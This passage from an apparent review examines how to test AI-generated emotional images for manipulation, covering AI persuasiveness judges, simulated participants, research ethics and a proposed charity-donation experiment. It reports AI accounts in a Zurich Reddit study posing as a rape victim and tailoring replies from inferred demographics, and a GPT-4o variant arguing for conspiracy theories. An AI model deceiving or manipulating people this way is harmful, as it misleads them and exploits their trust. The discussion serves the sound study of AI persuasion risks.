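To allow for generous and stingy raters, the researchers compared each score with the same person's other scores. A score in the person's top quarter counted as a vote for "persuasive", a score in the bottom quarter counted as a vote for "unpersuasive", and scores in between did not count. The score of 9 became a vote for "persuasive", and the other three scores became votes for "unpersuasive". A label required at least 75% of the votes to agree, so the picture was labelled unpersuasive.

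The picture's average score was 5.25, above the dataset average of 4.65. But these four people had rated only pictures about making coffee at home, so the label means that most of them found this one weaker than the others they saw for the same message.

A model then had to say whether the picture "persuasively" conveys the message. It answered yes, because a kitchen with a coffee machine suggests that making coffee there is easy. That is true, but it gives nobody a reason to stop buying coffee elsewhere. A comment in the paper on what seems to be the same picture also mentions long receipts and luxurious styling, which make home coffee look expensive.

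Lee and colleagues call this a message-relevance shortcut, in which the model treats anything relevant to the message as proof that a picture is persuasive. The wording of the question may also have contributed. The raters said how much a picture made them want to do something, while the model had to say whether the picture conveyed a message persuasively, and a picture can convey a message clearly without motivating anyone.

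The label also doesn't show that one of the four people gave the picture a 9. A test for manipulation should take that rating into account, because a picture that strongly affects a quarter of viewers could do real harm even if it has little effect on the rest. Both studies discarded the pictures that people disagreed about most, which makes the judges easier to score but removes many of the cases where viewers differ in susceptibility.

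### Whether the models' explanations can be trusted

Lee and colleagues tested four small open models on AI-generated pictures from *PVP*. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on persuasive pictures and its accuracy on unpersuasive ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Answer only | Explanation, then answer | After training on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
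| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.2% | 61.9% | 75.1% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.2% | 56.9% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7% | 55.2% | 75.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 50.6% | 52.0% | 72.5% |

Asking for an explanation first made three of the four models less accurate. Training on 823 examples with explanations helped all four. Larger models had written those explanations after being given the right answer. Training on the right answers alone worked nearly as well, with scores from 72.1% to 74.6%.

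The shortcut explains only some of the errors. Before training, it appeared in 65% of Phi's explanations for a "yes" but only 2% of Gemma's. Gemma was still wrong nearly half the time when its explanation came before its answer.

The researchers also checked whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that they matched the picture and reflected what led to the answer. They used three tests:

- *Groundedness* is whether the picture supports what the explanation says about it. The average rose from 61.5% before training to 79.3% after.
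- *Consistency* is whether the explanation supports the model's own answer. It rose from 90.3% to 99.1%.
- *Sensitivity* is whether the model becomes less confident in its answer when an image editor weakens the evidence that the explanation cited. It fell from 75.1% to 65.7%.

Training made the explanations more accurate and coherent, but the evidence they cited seemed to matter less to the answer. The sensitivity scores are hard to interpret precisely, because edits unrelated to the explanation also lowered confidence about half the time.

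A good explanation was also little evidence that the answer was right. After training, 82% of Qwen's explanations for correct answers passed the tests of groundedness and consistency, as did 81% of its explanations for wrong answers, so someone reading the explanations to find the judge's mistakes would mostly fail.

The reverse also happened. One model, rewarded only for correct answers, was given a picture for the message "Do not place flammable items near the gas stove". Its reasoning supported calling the picture persuasive, but its final answer was no, which was correct.

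Newer models are now available and may be better judges. Larger models weren't reliably better in Park and Kim's tests, where the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did slightly better than the 27-billion one. Even a model that predicted the ratings perfectly would leave a bigger problem unsolved.

### Ratings are not effects

A persuasiveness rating is a person's opinion about a picture. Someone can give a seatbelt picture an 8 and still drive home without a seatbelt. *PVP* had no control group and didn't measure people's beliefs or behavior before and after they saw a picture, so its scores can't show that any picture changed what people believed or did.

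People who already did what the message encouraged gave higher ratings than those who didn't (5.0 against 4.3), although they had the least left to change. People may also be poor judges of what influences them. Small and Verrochi's participants, for example, didn't seem to notice the effect of a sad face, and ratings would miss this kind of influence. Even an accurate report of wanting to act may not predict action, since the AI campaigners' effects on opinions were nearly unrelated to their effects on petition signatures.

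Kim and colleagues accept that ratings may not fully capture changes in behaviour. They reply that other researchers commonly use ratings, and that tracking behaviour for 596 messages would be impractical and would invade people's privacy. They plan to measure behaviour for a few topics. Their defence of how they built the dataset is reasonable, but until someone measures behaviour, nobody knows whether the highest-rated pictures are the ones that change it.

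The ratings also can't separate manipulation from honest persuasion, because the raters weren't asked whether a picture was true or whether it misled them.

### Simulated participants

A researcher could have a model play the participants in an experiment instead of asking it to rate a picture. The model would answer as, for example, a 39-year-old man with certain political views, once after a neutral picture and once after an emotional one. The researcher would repeat this for thousands of invented people. The difference between the average answers would be an estimate of the emotional picture's effect, which is closer to what a test needs than a rating is.

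The danger is that simulated answers can look human and still give the wrong effect. Suppose real people give $3.00 after a neutral picture and $3.10 after a picture of a crying child, and two simulations try to reproduce this:

| | Neutral picture | Crying child | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | $3.00 | $3.10 | $0.10 |
| Simulation A | $2.90 | $3.30 | $0.40 |
| Simulation B | $4.00 | $4.10 | $0.10 |

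Simulation A is never more than 20 cents from the real averages, but it makes the effect four times too large. Simulation B is a dollar too high both times and gets the effect exactly right. In general:

error in the effect = error with the emotional picture − error with the neutral picture

Errors that are equal cancel out, and errors in opposite directions add up. Checking that simulated people give realistic answers therefore isn't enough.

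Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in practice. They used a real experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku received a profile of each participant and the text that person had seen. The models then predicted the participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and number of trees earned in a tree-planting task, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

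The models' predictions of individual people's answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, only slightly worse than the 23 to 24 points for simple statistical regressions, which had the advantage of learning from real participants' answers. But the models' predictions of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10, so predicting individual answers well in a country didn't reliably mean predicting the messages' effects well there.

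Trying to make the models' answers more realistic could make their estimates of the effects less accurate. Showing the models real answers from similar people reduced the errors for individuals but increased the errors in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. With Claude 3 Haiku, the average error in the effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Prompting the models to reason from a person's values to their actions reduced the errors in the estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations. But it didn't reliably make individual answers more realistic, so a researcher who looked only at realism could easily have rejected this prompt.

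The simulations were worst at predicting behaviour. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with planting trees (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's basic simulation and 0.75 with the prompt about values. The simulated people acted on their beliefs much more reliably than real people. A simulated donor might likewise feel sorry for a child and give more, unlike the real people in Moche and colleagues' studies.

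Li and Ji found the same weak link between realism and accuracy in two further experiments with 20,785 people. They used small, fairly old models and only text about climate change. Their results show that realistic answers aren't evidence that a current multimodal model would succeed with charity pictures, but they don't show that it would fail.

### Screening pictures before a human study

Even if these objections hold, a judge can be useful without replacing human viewers. Li and Ji themselves suggest using simulated effects to choose which designs to test on people. A developer who has 1,000 pictures but can only afford to test 50 may do better with a weak judge than by picking at random.

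The benefit of selecting the 50 highest-scoring pictures out of 1,000 depends on the correlation *r* between the judge's scores and the pictures' real effects. If both are roughly normally distributed, the selected pictures will have an average effect about 2.06 × *r* standard deviations above the average of all 1,000. With *r* = 0.25 that is about half a standard deviation, a worthwhile gain, but with *r* = 0.05 it is only a tenth. The 0.25 reported in *PVP* can't be used as *r* here because it is a correlation with ratings, and no one has measured the correlation with effects.

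Some encouraging evidence supports using a judge to filter out pictures. GPT-5 rejected 217 of Park and Kim's 562 pictures, only two of which people had found persuasive. When the researchers added less clear-cut pictures, for a total of 4,531, it missed 6% of the persuasive ones. However, both results count pictures as persuasive if they were highly rated.

To validate a judge for screening, researchers would need pictures whose effects they had measured in randomised experiments. Those experiments would need to keep the accompanying text the same and measure the outcome that matters, such as donations. The judge shouldn't have been trained on those pictures. Li and Ji also recommend reporting results separately for each outcome and type of intervention, since a judge may predict sympathy well but donations badly.

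Measuring every picture's effect precisely would take an impractical number of participants. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.10 takes about 1,570 people per group, so testing 50 pictures would take nearly 80,000. A smaller study could compare a group of many high-scoring pictures with a group of many low-scoring ones, showing each participant one picture. Detecting a difference of 0.10 between the groups would take a little over 3,000 people, plus some extra to allow for differences between individual pictures. This would show whether the judge's ranking is useful overall, but not whether its score for a particular picture is accurate.

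Where no measured effects exist, Li and Ji suggest comparing the model's predictions with the results of similar past experiments or running a small pilot. If neither is possible, researchers can change the material, for example by editing out a child's tears, and see whether the prediction changes sensibly. When Li and Ji reversed the persuasive force of some climate messages, the predicted effects on beliefs mostly moved in the right direction, but the predicted effects on behaviour did not. Failing such a check is a good reason not to use a model's estimates, although passing it doesn't prove that they are accurate.

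Even a validated judge should still be checked. If people only see the pictures it selects, nobody will discover which ones it wrongly rejects, and the most serious mistake in a safety test is to miss a picture that manipulates people unusually well. The human study should therefore include a random sample of the rejected pictures.

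## Ethical limits on testing people

Studies of AI persuasion can raise serious ethical problems even without images. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers broke the forum's rules by not telling the people who received the replies that they were in an experiment or that an AI was writing to them.

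### The Zurich experiment

According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models such as GPT-4o wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, an AI judge picked one, and one of the system's accounts posted it after a random delay. In one version, other models first guessed the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could be tailored to them.

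Some accounts also invented identities, including a rape victim, a counsellor for abuse victims and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The moderators later released an archive of 1,532 comments, although The Decoder puts the total at 1,783. Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to label the archive, and it marked 43% of the comments as making a first-person claim to some identity. These claims, none of which came from a real person, included both harmless-sounding remarks about a job and claims to have survived rape.

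The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify it better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the committee approved arguments based on values, but that the researchers never sought approval when they switched to personalised replies.

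The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. When the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit removed the accounts and their comments, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

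The researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The first point is partly right, since people who know they are arguing with a machine may argue differently. But the researchers could still have asked permission from the moderators, who had helped with other studies, and expecting a refusal was a poor reason not to ask.

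Checking comments one at a time also misses harm to the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Jaidka and Ahmed likewise point out that rules about individual consent may not account for damage to a community.

The study's realism didn't even produce clear results. According to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*, an unpublished draft found the AI's comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by the "deltas" that members award to comments that change their view. But Pursuit objects that the study didn't control for bots, trolls, deleted posts or how the forum's reward system works. A delta may also reflect politeness, and nobody could follow up to check whether the person's opinion had changed.

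An earlier case more closely resembles a test of emotional images. In 2014, Facebook was criticized for secretly altering thousands of news feeds to see how friends' positive and negative posts affected users' moods, according to Swissinfo. A social network could run the same kind of experiment with AI-made pictures.

### A study that deceived people with safeguards

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini on people who had signed up for paid online tasks, and an ethics committee at Google DeepMind supervised the work. At the end, everyone saw a video and a written explanation of what had been false, and then had to take a quiz to check that they had understood it.

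But Akbulut and colleagues also deceived their participants. They invented non-profits, investment funds and supplements, led people in the policy studies to believe that local groups were partners in the research, and led people in the finance and health studies to believe that they were trying out a new AI service. Unlike the people in the other project, DeepMind's participants had chosen to take part in a study, could lose only a small bonus and learned the truth before they left.

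Independent academics chair DeepMind's committee, but it was still reviewing a test of Google's own product. A University of Oxford committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute both approved Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI and human persuaders. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) had no committee review, on the grounds that it only collected questionnaires and involved no intervention, though it did obtain consent and debrief everyone. The same reasoning would exempt almost any online test of persuasive pictures, since showing people a picture and asking questions about it could also be described as a questionnaire.

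### Consent, deception and minimal risk

American research rules draw on principles that a national commission published in 1979, now available on the US health department's website as HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*. Participants must agree freely, understand what they are agreeing to and be able to leave at any time. Researchers may hold back some information only if three conditions hold:

- The study truly cannot achieve its goals otherwise.
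- The hidden risks are no more than minimal, which usually means no greater than the risks of everyday life.
- The researchers have an adequate plan for debriefing, which means telling participants afterwards what was false or hidden.

Researchers must answer direct questions truthfully and never hide a risk to persuade someone to take part. The commission distinguished studies that disclosure would invalidate from those it would only make less convenient to run.

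The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) sets similar conditions for deception. It also forbids deceiving people about research that psychologists can reasonably expect to cause severe emotional distress. The code still applies while the association revises it. The British Psychological Society's code, as quoted by the University of St Andrews, calls deception inappropriate if people are likely to be uncomfortable or angry when they find out. Researchers can check this beforehand by describing the whole study to people who won't take part and asking whether they would object.

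US regulations also allow a committee to waive consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions: the research poses minimal risk, does not harm people's rights or welfare, is not practicable without the waiver and, where appropriate, gives people more information afterwards. A charity that sends two honest appeals with different photographs to random halves of its mailing list has a reasonable case for a waiver because its donors expect appeals anyway, but a study in which an AI account poses as a bereaved mother in a support group has almost no case.

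### Distress, invented children and mistaken gifts

A consent form for a test of emotional images should warn that some pictures show suffering. Giving this warning to everyone, including people who will see a neutral picture, keeps the comparison fair. However, people who expect something dreadful may react less to a picture of a sad child than they would if they saw it on a fundraising page.

Under the APA rule on deception, researchers may not deceive people about a study if they expect its pictures to be graphic enough to cause severe distress. They may show a very disturbing picture to people who know what is coming, or put a false caption under a mildly sad one and explain the deception afterwards.

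Sen and colleagues compare research like this to medical challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Such trials use the lowest dose that will answer the question. For pictures, that means trying a sad expression first and showing an emaciated body only if the sad expression isn't enough.

Most people may find a picture of a hungry child unpleasant and soon forget it, but it could be much worse for someone who has lost a child or lived through a famine. Asking participants about such experiences in order to exclude them could also be upsetting. It is probably better to describe the pictures plainly and let people decline without giving a reason. Anyone who stops halfway should still get full pay, because online workers often have to finish a task to be paid, and the risk of losing the money would make it harder for them to withdraw.

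These protections also change the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a related trauma. A picture raises the share who donate by 30 percentage points among them and by five points among everyone else, so the average effect is 7.5 points. If 80 of the 100 read the warning and decline, the average effect among those who remain is only about 5.5 points. Researchers should still give the warning, but they should report that the people most affected probably declined.

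Presenting an invented child as real is hard to justify, because a researcher who wants to know whether a sad face raises donations can use a real child and a true story. The lie is necessary only for studying its own effects, for example whether people give as much to an invented girl as to a real one. Even then, researchers could tell participants at the start that some details may be false and that they will find out which at the end. That would respect participants' choice better, though it might make them more suspicious than ordinary donors.

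Someone who gives money to a child who doesn't exist might regret it after learning the truth. The Rokia letters raised a milder version of this problem, because they misstated where the gifts would go. After a debriefing, researchers could ask people whether they want their money back, but many would be embarrassed to reclaim it from a charity. Returning it automatically, with an offer to pass it on to a real charity, puts less pressure on them. But regular participants may learn that their gifts always come back, and then giving in an experiment no longer costs them anything.

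### Whether debriefing undoes the effect

Psychologists have long known that people can keep believing something false after learning that the evidence for it was invented. This effect, called *belief perseverance*, is the main reason to doubt that debriefing is enough.

Some recent evidence on correcting false beliefs after an experiment is encouraging. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued in favour. Those participants then learned that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Their belief fell by 19.2 points,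 to nearly six points below where it had started. In a second experiment, with the ordinary GPT-4o, belief ended about three points below its starting level.

There are several reasons to doubt Costello and colleagues' results. They measured belief straight after the correction, so the false belief could have returned later. They didn't measure it again in a group that had been misled but not yet corrected, so some of the fall might have happened without the correction. People who have just heard that a claim was false also know which answer the researchers expect. And a conversation that rebuts each false claim is much more thorough than many debriefings. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), for example, describes a debriefing that revealed whether the persuader was a human or an AI and gave the correct quiz answers.

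A debriefing could also leave people too sceptical. That does little harm if they only become more sceptical of a false conspiracy theory than they were before. But if people who learn that a child was invented become less willing to believe real appeals, the debriefing has harmed people who had nothing to do with the study. Saeed Ismail's experience in Gaza suggests how easily a genuine person can be suspected of being fake. Researchers should therefore tell participants clearly which parts were true, including that the famine is real, if it is.

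Survey questions can themselves change people's beliefs. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan that followed people over several weeks and found that answering survey questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey offered an ordinary explanation as an alternative. A charity study that asks people whether they agree that "charities often invent victims" might also plant that idea, so offering two competing statements would be safer.

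Debriefing participants may correct a false belief without removing the feeling it caused. Someone upset by a picture of a starving girl may feel better on learning that she never existed. But if the photograph is genuine, there is no false belief to correct, because the girl really was starving. Genuine photographs avoid the problem of deception, but the distress they cause may be harder to relieve.

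### The people in the pictures

Research codes mainly protect participants, and a child in a charity photograph is not a participant. The APA rule on images, reproduced in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, requires psychologists to get consent when they record the people they are studying. It doesn't settle whether a researcher may show 3,000 people a photograph from an old charity appeal.

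A charity may have permission to use a child's picture, but a parent who agreed to a fundraising appeal didn't necessarily agree to a test of manipulation, in which a researcher might add tears to the child's face. The parent's agreement may also not have been entirely free if the family depended on the charity for food. The Belmont Report warns that a person's dependence can turn an ordinary inducement into undue influence, and though that passage is about research participants, the same concern applies here. Researchers could ask the family again, explain the experiment and make clear that refusing won't affect any aid. If they can't find the family, they should probably choose another picture.

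Using AI-generated children instead of real ones doesn't solve the problem of stereotypes, which Behnke and colleagues' regional reviewers noticed in the African pictures. A test might need hundreds of pictures of hungry children, and if nearly all of them show barefoot African children in front of mud huts, participants and other researchers will see the same stereotype repeatedly. Debriefing participants about one invented child doesn't correct the impression that African children typically live this way.

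The Belmont Report says researchers should count risks to society and to particular groups, so an ethics committee could reasonably ask who reviewed the pictures. Researchers could reduce stereotypes by varying the settings and showing adults who are dealing with the crisis themselves. If they are testing whether stereotyped pictures raise more money, they will need some of those pictures, but they should use only as many as the comparison requires.

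### Publishing the pictures and prompts

Other researchers need a study's materials to check its results, but a manipulator could use them too. After the Zurich experiment, the moderators feared that publication would encourage similar studies, while the researchers argued that their findings would help people defend themselves against AI manipulation. The researchers eventually withdrew the results, but this kept little secret. The comments are in a public archive, to which Jaidka and Ahmed have added their labels, and Retraction Watch linked to a copy of the draft findings after the original disappeared.

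Researchers who work with consenting participants often also publish much of their material. Akbulut and colleagues have released their test materials, and Costello and colleagues let anyone browse the conversations from their study, including those in which the AI successfully promoted a conspiracy theory. This lets critics examine what the AI did, which is particularly useful when a company is testing its own model.

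How much a study helps fraudsters depends on what the researchers release. One more picture of a sad child is of little use to them, because they can generate thousands and test them on real donors. A list of the pictures that raised the most money, with the prompts that produced them and the kinds of people they worked on, would be much more useful because it would let fraudsters skip that testing. Researchers could publish the questions, the neutral pictures, a few typical emotional ones and the average effects, and share the ranked pictures and best prompts only with other researchers who agree to conditions.

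Restricting access makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the materials. Somebody needs to be able to repeat the work, as the failed replications of the Rokia study show. But repeating it would require only the letters and photographs used in the experiment, not a system for finding ever more effective ones.

### Safe tests and realistic tests

The Belmont Report tells researchers to ask first whether they need human participants. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* built a simulated person for an AI to persuade, partly as an alternative to testing on people. But simulated people and AI judges have predicted real reactions too poorly to replace human participants, so researchers will still have to show the images to people.

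Every protection makes the test less like real life. A participant who has signed a consent form, read a warning and received a $3 bonus is in a different position from a lonely person who sees an image of a crying child at midnight and has a credit card to hand. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Even if a safe test finds a small effect, the effect may still be large outside the study.

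One way to work within these limits is to measure reactions to mild pictures and small sums, then estimate what stronger pictures and larger sums would do. The estimate depends on an assumption about how reactions change as the pictures get stronger and the sums get larger. People who give away 20% of a $3 bonus and 20% of a $30 bonus might not give away 20% of their savings. A sad picture might also lose its effect as it becomes more extreme, because viewers start to suspect manipulation.

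A more realistic test isn't always a better one, as the Zurich study showed. Researchers can get some realism without secrecy. For example, volunteers could agree to receive appeals from a study at some point during the next month, knowing that some may be misleading but not which ones. They would see the pictures on their own phones in ordinary life. The researchers would still have to return any money and explain everything afterwards, and volunteers would probably be more alert than other people. This wouldn't reproduce fraud against someone who suspects nothing, but deliberately defrauding people to find out how much they lose would itself harm them.

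### Testing vulnerable groups

The case for including vulnerable people in tests is that average effects may hide harm to the people who most need protection. Most viewers might give nothing after seeing a picture that persuades a recently bereaved person to give far more than they can afford. EU law bans certain AI practices that exploit vulnerability, and Akbulut and colleagues list the exploitation of vulnerable populations as a subject for future work. If researchers always exclude these groups, companies may declare a model safe based on tests of the people it is least likely to harm.

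The case against including vulnerable people is that their vulnerability can make consent less meaningful and harm more likely. The Belmont Report says researchers must justify involving such groups, and warns against choosing people because they are available or easy to manipulate. Sen and colleagues suggest screening out people with known risk factors for believing misinformation, such as insecure employment. Screening protects these people during the study, but the results then don't show how they would respond. It would also be difficult on online work platforms, where some participants may have insecure jobs and need the bonus more than the researchers assume.

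"Vulnerable" covers people in very different situations. Many older or poorer adults can understand a study and decide for themselves, and excluding them all would be condescending and uninformative. The case for including them is strong if the pictures are mild, the appeal is true and they can refuse without penalty. It is much weaker for people with severe dementia or a recent trauma, particularly if the study involves deception or graphic pictures. Researchers could learn something about these people's experiences without trying to manipulate anyone, by interviewing relatives, carers or those who have recovered.

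## How a test of emotional images could be built

Researchers have already tried most of the parts that a test of emotional images needs, but never all in one study:

| Study | What people saw | Outcome | Comparison | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and colleagues, first experiment | Letter with one child's photograph | Part of $5 | Letter with figures only | 121 | $2.83 against $1.17 |
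| Small and Verrochi | Flier with a child's sad face | Part of $10 | Same children, neutral face | 151 | $2.49 against $1.38 |
| Moche and colleagues, first study | Request with one child's photograph | Imaginary gift | Same request, no photograph | Nearly 1,000 | No significant difference |
| Lesner and Rasmussen | Letter about one victim | Real donations | Letter about statistical victims | 25,797 | No significant difference |
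| Baek and colleagues, third experiment | AI-made wildlife picture with an AI label | Part of $2, paid to a few | Same picture, photographer's credit | 180 | $1.20 against $1.61 |
| Genç and colleagues | Sad AI-made picture, then a chatbot | Part of an imaginary €10 | Chatbot, no picture | 344 | €1.36 less |
| Caffier and colleagues | AI-written posts | Part of 10 cents | Human-written posts | 1,300 | Slightly more for AI |
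| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | Text chat | Real petitions | Chat on a neutral topic | 14,779 | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signing |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donation study | Text chat | Part of £1 | Chat on a neutral topic | 2,888 | AI 21p more, canvassers 7p more |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Text chat | Beliefs, petitions, small bonuses | One-sided cards | 10,101 | More beliefs changed, no significant rise in donations |

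None of these studies paired the same words with an emotional AI-made picture and a neutral one and then counted real money. Small and Verrochi came closest, but used photographs of just two children. The design proposed below borrows from all of these studies, and nobody has run it.

### The groups and what they compare

Each participant gets a $5 bonus and can give any part of it to a real charity that feeds children during a drought. The appeal is a short text about a real seven-year-old, called Mariam to protect her identity, and other children in her village. Researchers randomly assign each person to one of six groups:

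- *No appeal.* People read a text of the same length about recycling.
- *Words only.* People read the appeal without a picture.
- *Neutral picture.* A model-made picture of an empty village courtyard stands beside the appeal.
- *Professional photograph.* Fundraisers choose a real photograph from the charity's library.
- *Group scene.* A model adds a dozen hungry children to the courtyard.
- *One child.* A model adds one hungry girl, whom readers will take to be Mariam.

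Everyone decides about the money before answering any questions about feelings, because those questions can change how much people give. The groups allow these comparisons:

| Difference in average gifts | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One child minus neutral picture | Added effect of the image |
| One child minus group scene | Effect of showing a single victim |
| One child minus professional photograph | The model's advantage over professionals |
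| Neutral picture minus words only | Effect of having any picture |
| Words only minus no appeal | Effect of the words |

The single-victim comparison measures only the effect of showing one child to readers who already know about her. Every version of the text names Mariam, so that the words are the same for all groups. But in Kogut and Ritov's study, the child's name accounted for most of the increase in gifts. Measuring the whole identifiable victim effect would therefore require a second text without her name.

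The comparison with professionals would show which pictures raise more money, but not why. Fundraisers must use existing photographs, while a model can generate a picture of almost any girl in any pose. An extra group, in which the model picks from the fundraisers' library, would separate the effect of skill at choosing pictures from the effect of being free to invent them.

Keeping the text the same can also favour one kind of picture. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) reports that people give more when image and wording carry the same emotion, so a picture of a sad girl might seem more effective beside an urgent text than beside a hopeful one. A safer design would use an urgent text and a hopeful text equally often in every group.

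Conversations are best left for a later test, because a chatbot that is shown the picture a person got will change its words to match it, so the wording will differ between pictures.

### Money and follow-up

The petition study partly addressed the problem of small stakes by randomly giving people bonuses of 50p, £1, £2 or £4. The AI's effect on donations was larger among those with £2 or £4 (12p, compared with 8p overall). Researchers testing pictures could likewise give some participants $1 and others $20 to see whether the effect grows with the stakes.

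For the follow-up, researchers can offer a new bonus some months later, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. They should also offer one to a separate random part of the sample after a week, because a single late follow-up can't show whether a vanished effect lasted a day or several months.

### Separating manipulation from persuasion

If people give more when they see the girl's picture, the picture is effective, but a good argument would also increase giving. Four additions to the design would help show how the picture does so.

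*Vary how much good the money does.* Suppose the charity runs two real programmes, and $5 buys ten days of meals in one and two days in the other. Half of each group that reads the appeal reads about the first programme and half about the second. People who weigh up the appeal should give more to the first. The question is whether the girl's picture weakens that response:

change in response = (child, ten days − child, two days) − (neutral, ten days − neutral, two days)

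A negative result means that people gave less weight to what their money would do when they saw the girl's picture. That would be fairly good evidence that the picture weakened their reasoning, because her hunger is no reason to ignore how many meals a gift buys.

A pilot study should check for two other reasons why people who see the girl might not give more to the better programme. Many of them may already be giving the whole $5. Or people may ignore the number of meals even beside a neutral picture, which would leave no response for the girl's picture to weaken.

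In the petition study's first experiment, participants could move money raised for the petition's organisation to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money with the organisation. A picture test could also end with a similar choice, which would show whether the girl's picture makes people stay with a charity when they have an alternative.

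*Varying whether the picture is true.* With the families' permission, researchers could edit a second version of each professional photograph to make the children look thinner than they were. A seventh group would see these versions. If the edited photographs raise more money than the originals, the extra money comes from the exaggeration. If they raise the same amount, exaggeration gives a dishonest fundraiser no advantage, although it still misleads donors.

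Half of the people who see a model-made girl or courtyard also see a label saying that AI made the picture. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive, but a label on the girl gives readers more important information, that this is not what Mariam looks like. Labelling the courtyard too would show how much people dislike AI pictures in general. If the label reduces gifts by 20 cents beside the girl and by five cents beside the courtyard, then about 15 cents of what people gave beside the unlabelled girl probably depended on believing that she was real.

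In the debriefing, researchers explain what was false and why they chose the picture. They then return the money and let people decide again whether to give. They should compare the average second gift across everyone in each group, including people who gave nothing the first time. Comparing only donors would be misleading, because the girl's picture may have drawn in half-hearted donors who would not have given if they had seen a courtyard instead.

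People who were manipulated into making a gift may still stand by it to avoid feeling foolish. Others may withdraw a gift they don't regret because the debriefing annoyed them. Giving everyone a similar debriefing, including those who saw the courtyard, partly corrects for the annoyance but not for the wish to avoid feeling foolish.

The response to the number of meals matters most if manipulation means bypassing reason, while the results for the edited photographs and the label matter most if it means a kind of trickery. A picture could easily count as manipulative under only one of these definitions.

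### Using many pictures

Genç and colleagues used only two pictures, so having more people talk to Alex would not have shown whether other pictures have the same effect. A different picture of a sad polar bear might have raised more.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) recommends treating pictures the way researchers already treat participants, as a sample from all those they might have used. An analysis that ignores differences between pictures can produce a significant effect that disappears with a new set of pictures. The same researchers demonstrated this bias in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), using well-known experiments as examples.

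Adding participants doesn't make up for having too few pictures. If each person sees one picture, the formula in Judd and colleagues' review gives this standard error for the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations:

standard error = √(2(1 − *v*)/*n* + 2*v*/*m*)

Here *n* is the number of people per group, *m* is the number of pictures per group, and *v* is the share of the variation in gifts that comes from differences between pictures of the same kind. As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same. Suppose *v* is only 1% and the true effect is *d* = 0.10. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a study needs:

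| Pictures per group | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough |
| 20 | About 7,190 |
| 50 | About 2,260 |
| 100 | About 1,840 |

With ten pictures per group, the chance of detecting the effect never rises above about 60%. If *v* were 5%, a study would need at least 79 pictures per group, however many people took part. Nobody seems to have measured *v* for donations to charity appeals, so a pilot would have to estimate it. Judd and colleagues cite one area of psychology in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 items for them to judge.

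Pairing the pictures reduces the effect of their backgrounds on the comparison. If a model starts with 100 courtyards and makes versions of each with a girl or a group, a courtyard that raises donations equally in every version doesn't change the difference between versions. Only variation in how much each girl adds to donations still matters. Editing may also change other details, so someone has to check the pairs.

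The professional photographs have no such counterparts, so that comparison needs many pictures on both sides. Twenty fundraisers could each choose five photographs. The analysis should then treat the fundraisers as a sample too and allow for some being better than others, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their canvassers. Using several image models instead of one would support a broader conclusion about AI.

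Caffier and colleagues show that variety on this scale is practical. They used 600 donation posts and rotated six charities through all the conditions, so no single writer, post or charity could determine the result. Their main analysis accounted for differences between participants and between charities, but not between individual posts.

### How many people the test needs

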